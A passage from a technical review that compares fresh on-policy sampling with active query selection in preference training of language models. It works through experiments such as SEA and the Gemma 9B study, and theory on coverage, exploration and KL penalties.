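Online training with randomly sampled pairs beat offline training at every model size and with all three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC). SEA beat random online training in all of these settings, by the widest margin with DPO. It needed between a fifth and a half as many labels as random online training to reach the same win rate. Liu and colleagues plot the gap between offline and online training but don't give figures for it, so the gain from fresh data can't be compared numerically with the gain from active selection.

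The saving in labels also overstates the effect of selection alone. After the first 1,000 samples, about 30% of SEA's training pairs carried synthetic labels from the reward-model ensemble, which did not count toward its label total, while the random online arm used no synthetic labels.

### Taking SEA apart

To find out which parts of SEA mattered, Liu and colleagues trained seven variants with DPO at the 1-billion-parameter scale. Some variants answered test prompts directly, and others wrote several responses and returned the one the reward models rated highest.

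| Queries | The policy learns from | Response at test time |
|---|---|---|
| Random, from the current policy | Annotator's labels | One sample |
| Thompson sampling, from the current policy | Annotator's labels | One sample |
| Thompson sampling, from the current policy | Annotator's and synthetic labels (SEA) | One sample |
| Random, from the current policy | Annotator's labels | Best of several |
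| Thompson sampling, from the current policy | Annotator's labels | Best of several |
| Thompson sampling, from the current policy | Annotator's and synthetic labels | Best of several |
| Thompson sampling, from the starting policy | Nothing, as it stays fixed | Best of several |

Selecting queries by Thompson sampling instead of at random, with nothing else changed, improved the policy, both with a single response at test time and with the best of several. This gain is due to selection, because two random picks out of 20 samples are equivalent to two ordinary samples, and the extra candidates matter only when a rule chooses among them. Adding synthetic labels then improved the policy further.

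Besides finding informative comparisons, Thompson sampling gives the policy better text to train on, because its first response is the one that some reward model scores highest out of 20. An experiment on query rules suggests that both effects contribute. Choosing the pair with the most uncertain outcome, regardless of quality, trained the policy better than double Thompson sampling did, and SEA's combination of one good response and one uncertain comparison worked better still.

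The variant with a fixed policy is the closest in these studies to active selection on stale responses. It stopped improving once its reward models converged, while the variants with a learning policy went on to do better. A good selection rule therefore didn't make up for using a fixed policy.

But this gap doesn't measure the effect of freshness alone, because the fixed variant lacked both fresh responses to label and a trained policy. At test time it could only return the best of a few responses from the starting model. To separate the two handicaps, the team could have selected queries from the starting model's responses, trained a policy on the resulting labels, and compared it with a policy trained on selected fresh queries. None of the three studies includes that first policy.

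Liu and colleagues also reran APL, the margin-based method of Muldrew and colleagues, with a new batch of responses at every update. At 1 billion parameters, APL needed far fewer labels than online training with random selection. This advantage shrank as the models grew, and at 6.9 billion parameters the two methods performed almost equally. When GPT-4o-mini replaced Skywork as the annotator, APL learned quickly at first, but random selection eventually overtook it. Well over a year later, the results of Oh and colleagues supported the same conclusion.

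SEA kept its lead in both of these tests, so it can beat random selection on fresh responses even at 6.9 billion parameters, at least on summaries and in tests run by SEA's developers. Summarising Reddit posts is also a narrow task, which makes it easier for a small ensemble to learn the annotator's preferences.

### Selecting from a policy that never changes

The fixed-policy variant follows *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), which studied selection without training the policy. Gemini Nano, a small Google model, wrote 100 responses to each prompt, and a rule chose two of them for labelling. A reward model learned from the labels. At test time, Gemini Nano again wrote 100 responses and the reward model picked the best one. A larger reward model based on Gemini Pro stood in for the annotator. It chose between the two responses at random with Bradley–Terry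 probabilities, so its labels were noisy, as people's are.

Dwaracherla and colleagues compared four rules:

- Passive exploration labels two ordinary samples, which amounts to random selection.
- Boltzmann exploration favours responses that a single reward model scores highly.
- Infomax picks the pair whose predicted outcome varies most across an ensemble of ten reward models, much like the rule of Christiano and colleagues.
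- Double Thompson sampling picks two responses that each have some chance of being the best.

Double Thompson sampling needed far fewer labels than passive exploration to reach a high win rate. It also beat Boltzmann exploration, so using the uncertainty of reward estimates evidently helps. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind, probably because it keeps requesting labels for any uncertain response, including ones that the reward model already rates as poor.

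This is good evidence that selection can help when the source of responses stays the same. But staleness could do little damage in this set-up, because picking the best of 100 samples can make any given response at most 100 times as likely as it was under Gemini Nano. In Anthropic's reinforcement-learning runs, the corresponding factor was about 70 billion on average. Labels on Gemini Nano's ordinary responses therefore stay more relevant to the final system than they would after full training.

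The experiment also shows how selection can partly replace fresh sampling. An improved policy generates more of the responses that a reward model scores highly. Boltzmann exploration and double Thompson sampling pick such responses from a large sample generated by the old model, so the labeled data shifts towards better text even though the policy is unchanged. If a later experiment also updated the policy, the update would provide part of that benefit without any selection.

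One would then expect the best rule to change once the policy starts learning, and some evidence suggests that it does. Double Thompson sampling beat infomax with the fixed Gemini Nano, but in SEA, where the policy was learning, the uncertainty rule trained a better policy than double Thompson sampling did. This may be because a policy that already writes good responses lets the selection rule favor informative ones. Liu and colleagues suggest instead that two equally good responses give DPO little contrast to learn from. Because the two studies also used different tasks and models, neither explanation is certain. But both suggest that developers shouldn't assume a selection rule that worked on a fixed pool will be the best one for an online run.

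### Four arms on a nine-billion-parameter model

Asghari and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the Gemini Nano study, added policy training and ran it on Gemma 9B. They used 200,000 training prompts on topics such as writing, coding, mathematics and summarisation, with one label per prompt. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, trained on human feedback, supplied the labels and also judged each policy against the starting model. Each arm differs from the one above it as follows:

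| Arm | Responses sent for labelling | Other changes from the arm above |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Two samples from the starting policy | – |
| Periodic | Two samples from a policy renewed every 25,600 labels | Reward model and policy trained again from the start each time |
| Online | Random two of 16 samples from a policy renewed every 64 labels | Small updates in place of retraining, an "affirmative nudge", more and wider pairs for policy updates |
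| Information-directed | Pair with the highest ensemble variance among 16 samples | Larger reward-model head, ensemble of 100 extra heads |

All the arms trained the policy on its own current responses, guided by a reward model. In the offline arm, only the responses used to train the reward model were stale.

Asghari and colleagues show one win-rate curve per arm but don't quantify the differences between them. The other three arms did much better than offline training. The Weekly Salt's newsletter review, *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, notes that periodic and plain online training helped but did not close the gap to the information-directed arm. Both freshness and selection therefore appear to have contributed, but attributing the gains to either depends on how well each step between arms isolates its cause.

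Comparing offline with periodic training is the cleanest test of freshness, because little changes except that the labeled responses come from newer policies. Each periodic policy starts from the same weights as the offline one, follows the same update rule and uses all the labels collected so far. Asghari and colleagues say that shorter periods help more, but that training new models from scratch so often soon takes too much computing time.

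The step from periodic to online training brings even fresher responses, but several other changes come with it. The most important is probably the affirmative nudge. For a pair of responses, the policy update raises or lowers the probability of each one by a weight of

$$p - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon,$$

where $p$ is the reward model's estimate of the chance that this response beats the other, and $\epsilon$ is the nudge, a small positive number. Suppose that the reward model gives one response a 70% chance. Without a nudge, the weights are +0.20 for that response and −0.20 for the other. With a nudge of 0.05, they become +0.25 and −0.15, so the update encourages the better response more than it discourages the worse one.

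Without the nudge, online training improved for a while and then collapsed. Lowering the learning rate delayed the collapse, and going back to an earlier checkpoint avoided its effects, but both gave worse results than the nudge. The nudge probably works because it counters a known problem with contrastive training, which can make both responses in a pair less likely. Some of the online arm's lead therefore depends on a change to the update rule that the offline and periodic arms did not have. For those arms, the safeguard was instead to keep whichever checkpoint scored best on 1,000 test prompts.

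The online arm also got more training out of each label. It updated the policy on the labelled pair and on the best and worst of the 16 responses, as scored by the reward model. It then did the same kind of training on 64 more prompts without collecting labels for them. An offline update used two random responses per prompt. Asghari and colleagues could have given the offline arm the same extra pairs, because they require only a reward model. Since they did not, the gain from periodic to online training is an upper estimate of the fresher responses' contribution, unless the other changes hurt performance.

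They also tried online training without a reward model, updating the policy directly on the annotator's choices. The best version did somewhat better than offline training but much worse than the online arm with a reward model. Chen and colleagues found a similar difference when they trained directly on GPT's scores. In both cases, using a reward model produced much more improvement from a limited number of labels.

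### The highest-variance pair

The last step, from online to information-directed training, nearly isolates the effect of selection. Both arms sample 16 responses from the current policy, label one pair per prompt and use the nudge. In online training the pair is chosen at random, while in information-directed training it is the pair whose predicted preference has the highest variance across the ensemble. The reward model's output head also changes from a single linear layer to a small network, but this probably matters little because the larger head did not improve any of the other arms.

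In one example of how the rule works, the prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. Among the 16 responses, the pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which differ only in wording. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral.", and the reward model can learn something about the right answer from a label on that pair.

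A random draw will often produce pairs like the first one, especially for prompts with short answers. Part of the selection effect may therefore come from avoiding near-duplicates, which doesn't require an ensemble. Asghari and colleagues could have tested this with an arm that picked the two least similar responses. If that arm had done as well, developers could get the same benefit much more simply, although the extra heads add only well under 5% to the number of parameters.

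The selected pair also enters the policy update, so the policy gets more contrast to learn from. In Oh and colleagues' experiments, the policy trained only on selected pairs, so unrepresentative choices could do a lot of harm. Here the policy trains mostly on pairs that the acquisition function did not choose, which may make an aggressive selection rule safer. But selection can work without a separate reward model. In SEA's variant without synthetic labels, the policy learned only from the selected pairs and still did better than with random ones.

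### The tenfold saving and the thousandfold one

The information-directed arm needed fewer than 20,000 labels to reach a win rate that required more than 200,000 with offline training. This measured tenfold reduction combines the effects of fresher responses, query selection, the nudge and the additional policy updates.

At that point, the periodic arm had not yet refreshed its responses, because its first new policy appeared after 25,600 labels. Its first 20,000 labels were therefore the same as offline training. Comparing against the periodic arm at the same number of labels can't separate the sources of the tenfold saving or show how much of the benefit a few early rounds would have brought.

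The online arm would make it possible to divide the gain between fresh data and selection, although the shares would again depend on whether the gain is measured as a ratio or as a number of labels saved. For example, if the online arm needed 50,000 labels to reach the same win rate, the online step would have cut the requirement by a factor of 4, from 200,000 labels, and selection would have cut it by a further factor of 2.5, to 20,000. But selection would account for only 30,000 of the 180,000 labels saved.

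The larger claim, a thousandfold saving at a million labels, is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted the curve

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

to the win rates of the offline and information-directed arms, where $n$ is the number of labels and each arm has its own $a$ and $b$. Setting the two curves equal gives

$$\log n_{\text{offline}} = \frac{b_{\text{directed}}}{b_{\text{offline}}}\,\log n_{\text{directed}} + \text{constant}.$$

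In the measured range, 20,000 directed labels match about 200,000 offline ones, and a million are projected to match a billion. Between these two points, directed labels grow by a factor of 50 and offline labels by a factor of 5,000, so the ratio of the exponents must be about $\log 5000 / \log 50 \approx 2.2$.

A small error in that ratio would change the estimate a lot. If the ratio were 1.8, a million directed labels would match about 230 million offline ones. The estimate also assumes that the offline curve holds all the way to a billion labels, although the training set had only 200,000 prompts with one label each. Finally, the formula assumes that every method approaches a win rate of 100% with enough labels, but offline training may level off below that.

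In this study and in SEA, the annotator also judged the results, so part of either effect could come from the model learning that annotator's quirks faster. This is less of a concern for the comparison by Chen and colleagues because its benchmarks did not depend on the evaluator they had trained, but it found the smallest gains.

The three studies can be set side by side only in their own units:

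| Study | Freshness effect | Selection effect on fresh responses | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, Llama-2 7B | +0.34 points on AlpacaEval 2; +0.98 and −0.56 on MMLU with and without examples | +0.15 points on AlpacaEval 2; +0.26 and +0.44 on MMLU, all within the noise | Freshness: prompts, and 200 against about 1,500 training examples |
| Liu and colleagues, Pythia 1B to 6.9B | Positive at every size, shown as curves | Positive; full SEA needs a half to a fifth as many labels as random online training | Selection: synthetic labels, which one variant at 1B removes |
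| Asghari and colleagues, Gemma 9B | Positive for periodic and online training, shown as curves | Positive, shown as a curve; over tenfold saving in labels together with freshness | Freshness: nudge and extra policy updates in the online arm. Selection: larger reward-model head |

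## What theory predicts for fresh sampling and for deliberate exploration

The experiments on language models found gains from both fresh responses and selected queries, but each covered only a few models and tasks. Theorists have tried to work out more generally when either should help, by proving how many labels a method needs under stated assumptions. Some prove that sampling from the current policy is enough, while others prove that it can fail for an exponentially long time. Most of this apparent conflict is explained by how rare the best responses are under the starting policy and how far the KL penalty lets the policy move towards them.

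### What the labels have to cover

Suppose that the labelled responses came from a source $\mu$ and that training produces a policy $\pi$. The coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between the probabilities that the two give to any response:

$$C = \max_{x,y}\ \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}$$

If the policy produces some response 20% of the time and the source produced it 1% of the time, $C$ is at least 20. A reward model's average squared error can be up to $C$ times as large on the policy's responses as on the labelled ones, so a smaller $C$ is better.

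Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, compare global and local coverage. Global coverage bounds $C$ for every possible policy, including one that always writes the starting policy's least likely response. For language models that bound is extremely large. If each token in a 100-token response has a probability of one half, the response has a probability of about $10^{-30}$, so $C$ is at least $10^{30}$. Local coverage bounds $C$ only for policies within a given KL divergence of the starting policy.

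Song and colleagues prove that offline DPO needs global coverage, while reinforcement learning against a reward model needs only local coverage. Their example has three responses, like the one from Xu and colleagues, but DPO makes only small errors on the responses in the data. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and DPO's implicit reward is 0.01 too low for both labelled responses. Each then gets $e^{-0.1}$, or about 90.5%, of its optimal probability. The remaining 9.5% can go to the third response, which the starting policy never produces, and the KL divergence becomes infinite. Reinforcement learning avoids this because it computes the KL penalty on the policy's own samples, where the third response would appear.

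In this proof, "online" means that the policy samples new responses and a reward model trained on the old labels scores them, without any new labels. The theorem therefore applies to experiments like those of Tang and colleagues and Swamy and colleagues, in which both arms used the same labels. Song and colleagues also tested this by adding a KL penalty to DPO, computed on the policy's own unlabelled samples. On Reddit summaries, the win rate rose from 42.2% to 46.4% with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and from 44.4% to 50.5% with a 2.8-billion-parameter one. Some of the benefit of fresh samples evidently comes from restraining the policy on responses that have no labels.

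For new labels, the most useful starting point is a formula from Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*. Let $J$ be the KL-penalised objective, $r$ the true reward, $\hat r$ the learned reward, $\pi^*$ the best policy and $\hat\pi$ the policy that training on $\hat r$ produces. Then

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r - \hat r] + \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat r - r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \hat\pi).$$

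The first term is large if the learned reward underrates responses that the best policy would write, and the second is large if the learned reward overrates responses that the trained policy writes. Fresh sampling directly reduces the second term, because the policy keeps producing the overrated responses and the annotator can mark them down. It reduces the first term only if the current policy sometimes writes what the best policy would. Exploration is meant to help when the current policy doesn't write those responses.

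Xiong, Dong and colleagues build the same distinction into their algorithm. If the existing data cover the best policy's responses well, they draw the second response in each pair from a reference policy and don't explore. Otherwise, they look for the second response that past comparisons leave most uncertain.

### A best response that starts at one in a hundred

Suppose that the starting policy gives a prompt's best response a probability of 0.01, that all the other responses are equally good, and that the best one has a reward advantage of $3\beta$. The optimal policy multiplies its odds by $e^3$, or about 20:

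$$p' = \frac{0.01\,e^{3}}{0.01\,e^{3} + 0.99} \approx 0.17$$

The best response appears in 2% of pairs drawn from the starting policy and 31% of pairs drawn from the optimal policy. A batch of 1,000 labels would include it about 20 times with the starting policy and 309 times with the optimal policy.

This starts to help before the policy has learned the whole advantage. If the first round recovers half of it, the probability rises to 0.043 and the share of pairs to 8.5%. The next batch contains over four times as many useful comparisons as the first, which allows a better estimate and a further rise in the probability.

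The number of labels this saves depends on $\beta$. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the reward gap is 0.3, and the best response wins 57% of its comparisons. Distinguishing 57% from an even split by two standard errors takes about 180 comparisons between the best response and another one. Stale data from the starting policy would eventually supply them, but it would take about 9,100 labels, 14 times the roughly 650 needed with data from the optimal policy.

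Query selection can also raise the share of pairs that contain the best response. Suppose the policy generates 20 responses and an ideal rule always includes the best response in the pair if it is among them. The share rises from 2% to 18% on the starting policy's responses, and from 31% to 98% on the optimal policy's. The relative gain is larger on stale responses (ninefold, against about threefold on fresh ones), but the absolute gain is larger on fresh responses (67 percentage points, against 16). Real rules would gain less because they can't reliably identify the best response before it is labelled.

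### A best response that starts at one in a million

If the best response has a starting probability of one in a million and the same advantage, the optimal policy writes it only once in 50,000 responses. Ten thousand random pairs from the starting policy have a 2% chance of including it. Fresh sampling would almost certainly never find it.

However, missing the response lowers the KL-penalised objective by only about $0.00002\beta$, compared with $0.17\beta$ in the first example. The response is so rare that the penalty offsets nearly all the gain from producing it.

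Missing the response causes a large loss when its advantage is much larger. At $20\beta$, the optimal policy produces the response 99.8% of the time, and a policy that misses it falls about $6\beta$ short of the optimum. The chance of seeing it in the first 10,000 pairs is still 2%, since the starting policy is the same. Until someone labels it, the policy can learn about it only by generalising from similar responses. Choosing from 20 samples per prompt wouldn't help much either, because the response has only an 18% chance of appearing among the 200,000 samples.

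Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove a general version of this. Even with only two possible responses and any $\beta$ below about 0.087, they can construct a starting policy from which online DPO is likely to stay well short of the optimum for

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{1/(8\beta)}$$

rounds, with one labelled pair per round. At a $\beta$ of 0.05, that guarantees failure for only six pairs. At 0.01, it guarantees failure for about 134,000. Xie and colleagues stress that this isn't the familiar problem of stale data, since the policy samples its own responses in every round.

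### Optimism

Their remedy, XPO, uses optimism in the face of uncertainty, which means treating each option as if it were as good as the data allow. Either the option turns out to be good, or the resulting label corrects the mistake. In the formula of Xiong, Dong and colleagues, an optimistic reward is never too low for the best policy's responses, so the first term can't be positive. That leaves only errors on the policy's own responses, which the next labels address.

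XPO puts this into practice by adding one term to the DPO loss,

$$\alpha \sum_i \log \pi(\tilde y_i \mid x_i),$$

where the $\tilde y_i$ are responses from the starting policy. Minimising the term makes those responses less likely and so moves probability to others. With two possible responses, it has to go to the rare one. A language model has vastly more alternatives, most of them gibberish, so the labels and the network's ability to generalise have to supply the direction.

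The number of labels XPO needs depends on coverability, the coverage coefficient of the best possible dataset. If there are only two possible responses, coverability is at most 2, even if the starting policy's own coefficient is a million, because a dataset with equal shares of both responses would cover every policy. For language models, coverability could be far larger. The XPO loss is also non-convex, and Xie and colleagues expect it to become harder to minimise as $\beta$ shrinks, which is when exploration matters most.

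XPO explores by changing what the policy writes. An acquisition function such as SEA's Thompson sampling picks from responses the policy has already written, so the proof for XPO doesn't carry over to it. The theoretical argument for finding very rare responses therefore only weakly supports query selection as most developers would practise it.

### Choosing prompts at random

*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) gives a separate argument for selecting prompts, based on a case in which drawing them at random leaves a large error. There are $N$ prompts with two responses each, and the reward depends on two features. On all prompts but one, the responses differ only in the first feature. On the remaining prompt, the first feature favours the wrong response, but the second outweighs it. A developer who never draws that prompt learns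 nothing about the second feature and gets the prompt wrong.

With 10,000 prompts and 100 labels, this happens at least 98% of the time, and the loss on the odd prompt is 9.2 units of reward. An active rule that queries the least explored direction would reach the odd prompt by its second label. Das and colleagues prove that their rule's error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of labels.

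But they measure the error on the worst prompt. Averaged over all 10,000 prompts, the loss is less than 0.001, which is too small for any win rate to detect. The result could matter to a developer worried about a rare but dangerous failure, but it gives little reason to expect random selection to do badly on average quality.

### Why a weak opponent wastes labels

A label can also be uninformative when one response is much better than the other, because the Bradley–Terry curve is nearly flat there. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Avoiding exp(Rmax) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* that, for this reason, earlier guarantees for online methods, including XPO's, require a number of labels that grows exponentially with the range of the reward.

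Suppose two good responses have rewards of 5 and 6, and a weak response has a reward of 0. The good responses beat the weak one 99.3% and 99.8% of the time. Telling which of the two is better from those win rates takes about 4,100 labels, again using a threshold of two standard errors. If the two are compared directly, the better one wins 73% of the time, and about 15 labels are enough.

One argument for fresh sampling doesn't depend on coverage. If one response in each pair comes from the starting policy, an improved policy's response wins nearly every comparison, and the labels no longer help the policy improve further. XPO still takes one response from the starting policy, because Xie and colleagues found that drawing both from the current policy can stop the algorithm from exploring when $\beta$ is small.

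SE-POPO, the method of Chen, Chen and colleagues, is a compromise that draws the second response from a frozen policy and periodically replaces that policy with a better one. Its exploration bonus depends on the predicted chance of beating the frozen policy instead of on the reward. They prove that the number of labels it needs grows with the seventh power of the reward range, which is still steep but no longer exponential.

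They also ran an ablation using ordinary iterative DPO with no exploration bonus. One arm drew both responses from the current policy, and the other drew one from the current policy and one from the initial policy. In the second round, their win rates against the initial model were almost the same, at 86.95% and 86.83%. In the third, they were 91.24% with two current responses and 89.44% with one. The direction and timing of this gap fit the argument, since the initial policy becomes a weaker opponent as training goes on. The gap is small, but win rates against the initial model may understate it because that model is a weak opponent.

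In the main experiment, Chen, Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds with each method. The first three columns give win rates on held-out prompts, judged by the reward model that supplied the labels, and the last gives AlpacaEval 2 scores adjusted for length:

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | AlpacaEval 2 after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 62.4 | 66.6 | 72.4 | 36.1 |
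| XPO | 62.6 | 67.3 | 73.0 | 38.2 |
| SE-POPO | 62.5 | 68.2 | 73.3 | 40.1 |

Two further rounds of ordinary iterative DPO added ten points on held-out prompts, while exploration always added fewer than two. The extra rounds also brought more labels and more training, so the ten points aren't due to fresh data alone. Exploration looks more valuable on AlpacaEval 2, where it added up to four points. But that benchmark uses a different judge from the one used in training, and Chen, Chen and colleagues say it gives little insight into how well algorithms of this kind work in practice.

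### When the current best guess is enough

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, reach the opposite conclusion about exploration. Their algorithm fits a model to all the labels so far, computes the policy that would be optimal if the model were correct, and samples from it without a bonus for uncertainty. They prove that its regret, the total shortfall from the optimum over all rounds, grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Going from a thousand rounds to a million would double a logarithmic regret but multiply a square-root regret by about 32.

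The proof relies on the KL penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy that could be optimal gives a response more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times its probability under the starting policy. The starting policy can therefore already produce any response that an optimal policy would give. The same factor multiplies the bound on regret. The factor is about 2.7 when $\beta$ is 1, about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1, and about 485 million when $\beta$ is 0.05.

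Xie and colleagues' example of failure is therefore compatible with this result, because both allow greedy sampling to take exponentially long in $1/\beta$. Wu and colleagues study how performance improves as labels accumulate at a fixed $\beta$, while Xie and colleagues consider what happens as $\beta$ shrinks. The simulations that support greedy sampling used $\beta = 1$ and only six possible responses, so there was almost nothing to discover by exploring. Greedy sampling still accumulated slightly more regret than the optimistic methods.

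The fast rate for greedy sampling isn't strong evidence that fresh data helps either. The algorithm takes the second response in every pair from the starting policy, and Wu and colleagues prove a similarly fast rate for a version that uses only a fixed dataset, provided that the dataset covers the starting policy's responses. With a strong enough KL penalty, the policy stays so close to the starting policy that old responses remain relevant.

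### Coverage that improves during training

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) makes the best theoretical case for fresh sampling without exploration. It tracks how coverage changes from round to round, whereas earlier analyses mostly treated coverage as a fixed property of the data. If a batch is large enough, the updated policy falls in a region around the best policy where coverage is better, so the next batch is more informative and the next error is smaller. The first worked example follows this pattern.

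They study policies whose log-probabilities are linear in known features, and they measure coverage over those features instead of over exact responses. Let $R$ limit how far the best policy can lie from the starting one, and let $\varepsilon$ be the error that the developer will accept. Leaving out constants and some logarithms, the numbers of labels are

$$n_{\text{offline}} \approx \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad n_{\text{on-policy}} \approx \max\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\ C \ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

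If $C$ is 1,000, $R$ is 5 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, offline training needs about 400,000 labels and on-policy training about 10,000. Poor coverage increases the number of labels offline training needs at every level of precision, but it affects on-policy training mainly at the start.

Fresh sampling still needs at least about $C$ labels in each batch for the improvement to begin. In the first worked example, the best policy's coverage coefficient is 17, so this requirement is trivial. For the one-in-a-million response with an advantage of $20\beta$, the coefficient is about a million. Kim and colleagues therefore agree with Xie and colleagues that fresh sampling can stall at the beginning, and they disagree only about how much exploration adds after improvement begins.

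They also propose a way to avoid the extra labels needed at the start. Half of the responses come from the current policy and half from a fixed design, computed before training, that spreads the comparisons over all the features. Two rounds are then enough, and the number of labels no longer depends on coverage. But computing the design requires going through every prompt and every possible response, which isn't feasible for a language model. Coreset selection is a roughly similar method that is practical, but it can only choose among responses that a policy has produced.

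Their analysis also helps explain why resetting the reference model had such a large effect in Xu, Li and colleagues' experiments. Each reset applies the reward again to the previous result. In the first worked example, the best response would have a probability of 0.17 after one exact round, 0.80 after two and 0.99 after three, even if the policy learned nothing new about the reward in the later rounds. Kim and colleagues regard this as a flaw, because the policy eventually collapses onto a single response instead of approaching the KL-penalised optimum. However, the collapse would raise the policy's score on a benchmark that measures only response quality.

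### How the choice of sampler changes DPO's speed

Shi, Zhou and Du (2025), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, study how quickly DPO converges without label noise. They assume exact gradients, which amounts to unlimited labels, and a policy with a separate adjustable number for each response. If training samples both responses in each pair uniformly, the error after $T$ updates is at most $0.588^T$. Their mixed sampler draws some pairs uniformly and, in the rest, tends to pair a response that training has made more likely with one that it has made less likely. The error is then at most $0.611^{2^T-1}$. After five updates, the two bounds are about 0.07 and 0.0000002.

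The mixed sampler is faster because pairs with a wide reward gap produce weak updates, and it compensates by drawing more of them. Shi, Zhou and Du assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, where the Bradley–Terry curve never gets very flat, and they use exact gradients, so their analysis doesn't count labels. With a wide reward range and a limited number of labels, drawing more of these pairs could easily waste labels, so the result does not necessarily contradict the advice of Chen, Chen and colleagues to avoid them.

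Shi and colleagues class both offline DPO and on-policy DPO as uniform sampling, relative to different underlying distributions, so the convergence rates don't predict a freshness effect. Their experiments found one anyway. They trained language models for three rounds, with a reward model as both annotator and judge. These are the final win rates against the starting model on held-out prompts, averaged over three seeds:

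| Source of the two responses | Safe-RLHF prompts | Iterative-Prompt dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the starting policy | 73.3% | 79.0% |
| One from the current policy, one from the starting policy | 78.7% | 82.1% |
| Both from the current policy | 78.3% | 83.5% |
| Mixed sampler | 80.7% | 84.4% |

Replacing two stale responses with two fresh ones added 5.0 and 4.5 points. The mixed sampler added a further 2.4 and 0.9, though the 0.9 is within the variation between seeds. Replacing only one stale response gave most of the benefit. This fits the small difference in the ablation by Chen, Chen and colleagues, and suggests that three rounds are too few for a weak opponent to do much harm.

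### Which assumptions fit language models

The strength of the KL penalty matters most. According to Kim and colleagues, developers typically set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. With rewards between 0 and 1, the factor $e^{1/\beta}$ in Wu and colleagues' guarantee then lies between 22,000 and $10^{43}$, so the guarantee means little in practice. Anthropic's policies also moved much further from their starting model than a strong penalty would allow. In this respect, language models seem closer to the cases that Xie and colleagues worry about.

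However, these ratios apply to exact strings of text, and a good summary can be worded in an enormous number of ways. Each wording may be very unlikely even if the starting policy writes some version of a good summary quite often. A steady shift in style can also produce a huge ratio for a whole response, because small changes at each token multiply. Coverage over features, which Kim and colleagues analyse, is probably a more relevant measure. By that measure, the best responses in summarisation and ordinary chat are more likely to resemble the one-in-a-hundred case than the one-in-a-million case. The case for exploration is much stronger for novel proofs, which Xie and colleagues give as an example of what a policy is unlikely to produce by chance.

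The reward range also varies by task. If every pair had the same reward gap, the 60% to 75% agreement between human labellers that Melo and colleagues cite would imply a gap of about 1 to 1.8, where the Bradley–Terry curve is still fairly steep. The exponential growth in data requirements that Chen, Chen and colleagues identify is therefore probably mild for human judgements of style, but it could be severe for questions with a single correct answer, the case they emphasise.

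The main guarantees on both sides assume that the class of policies or reward functions includes one that matches people's preferences exactly, which is clearly false for language models. Ackermann and colleagues showed that more old labels can't always correct an imperfect reward model, so fresh data may help more than these theorems imply. Exploration may help less, because its uncertainty estimates come from the same imperfect model.
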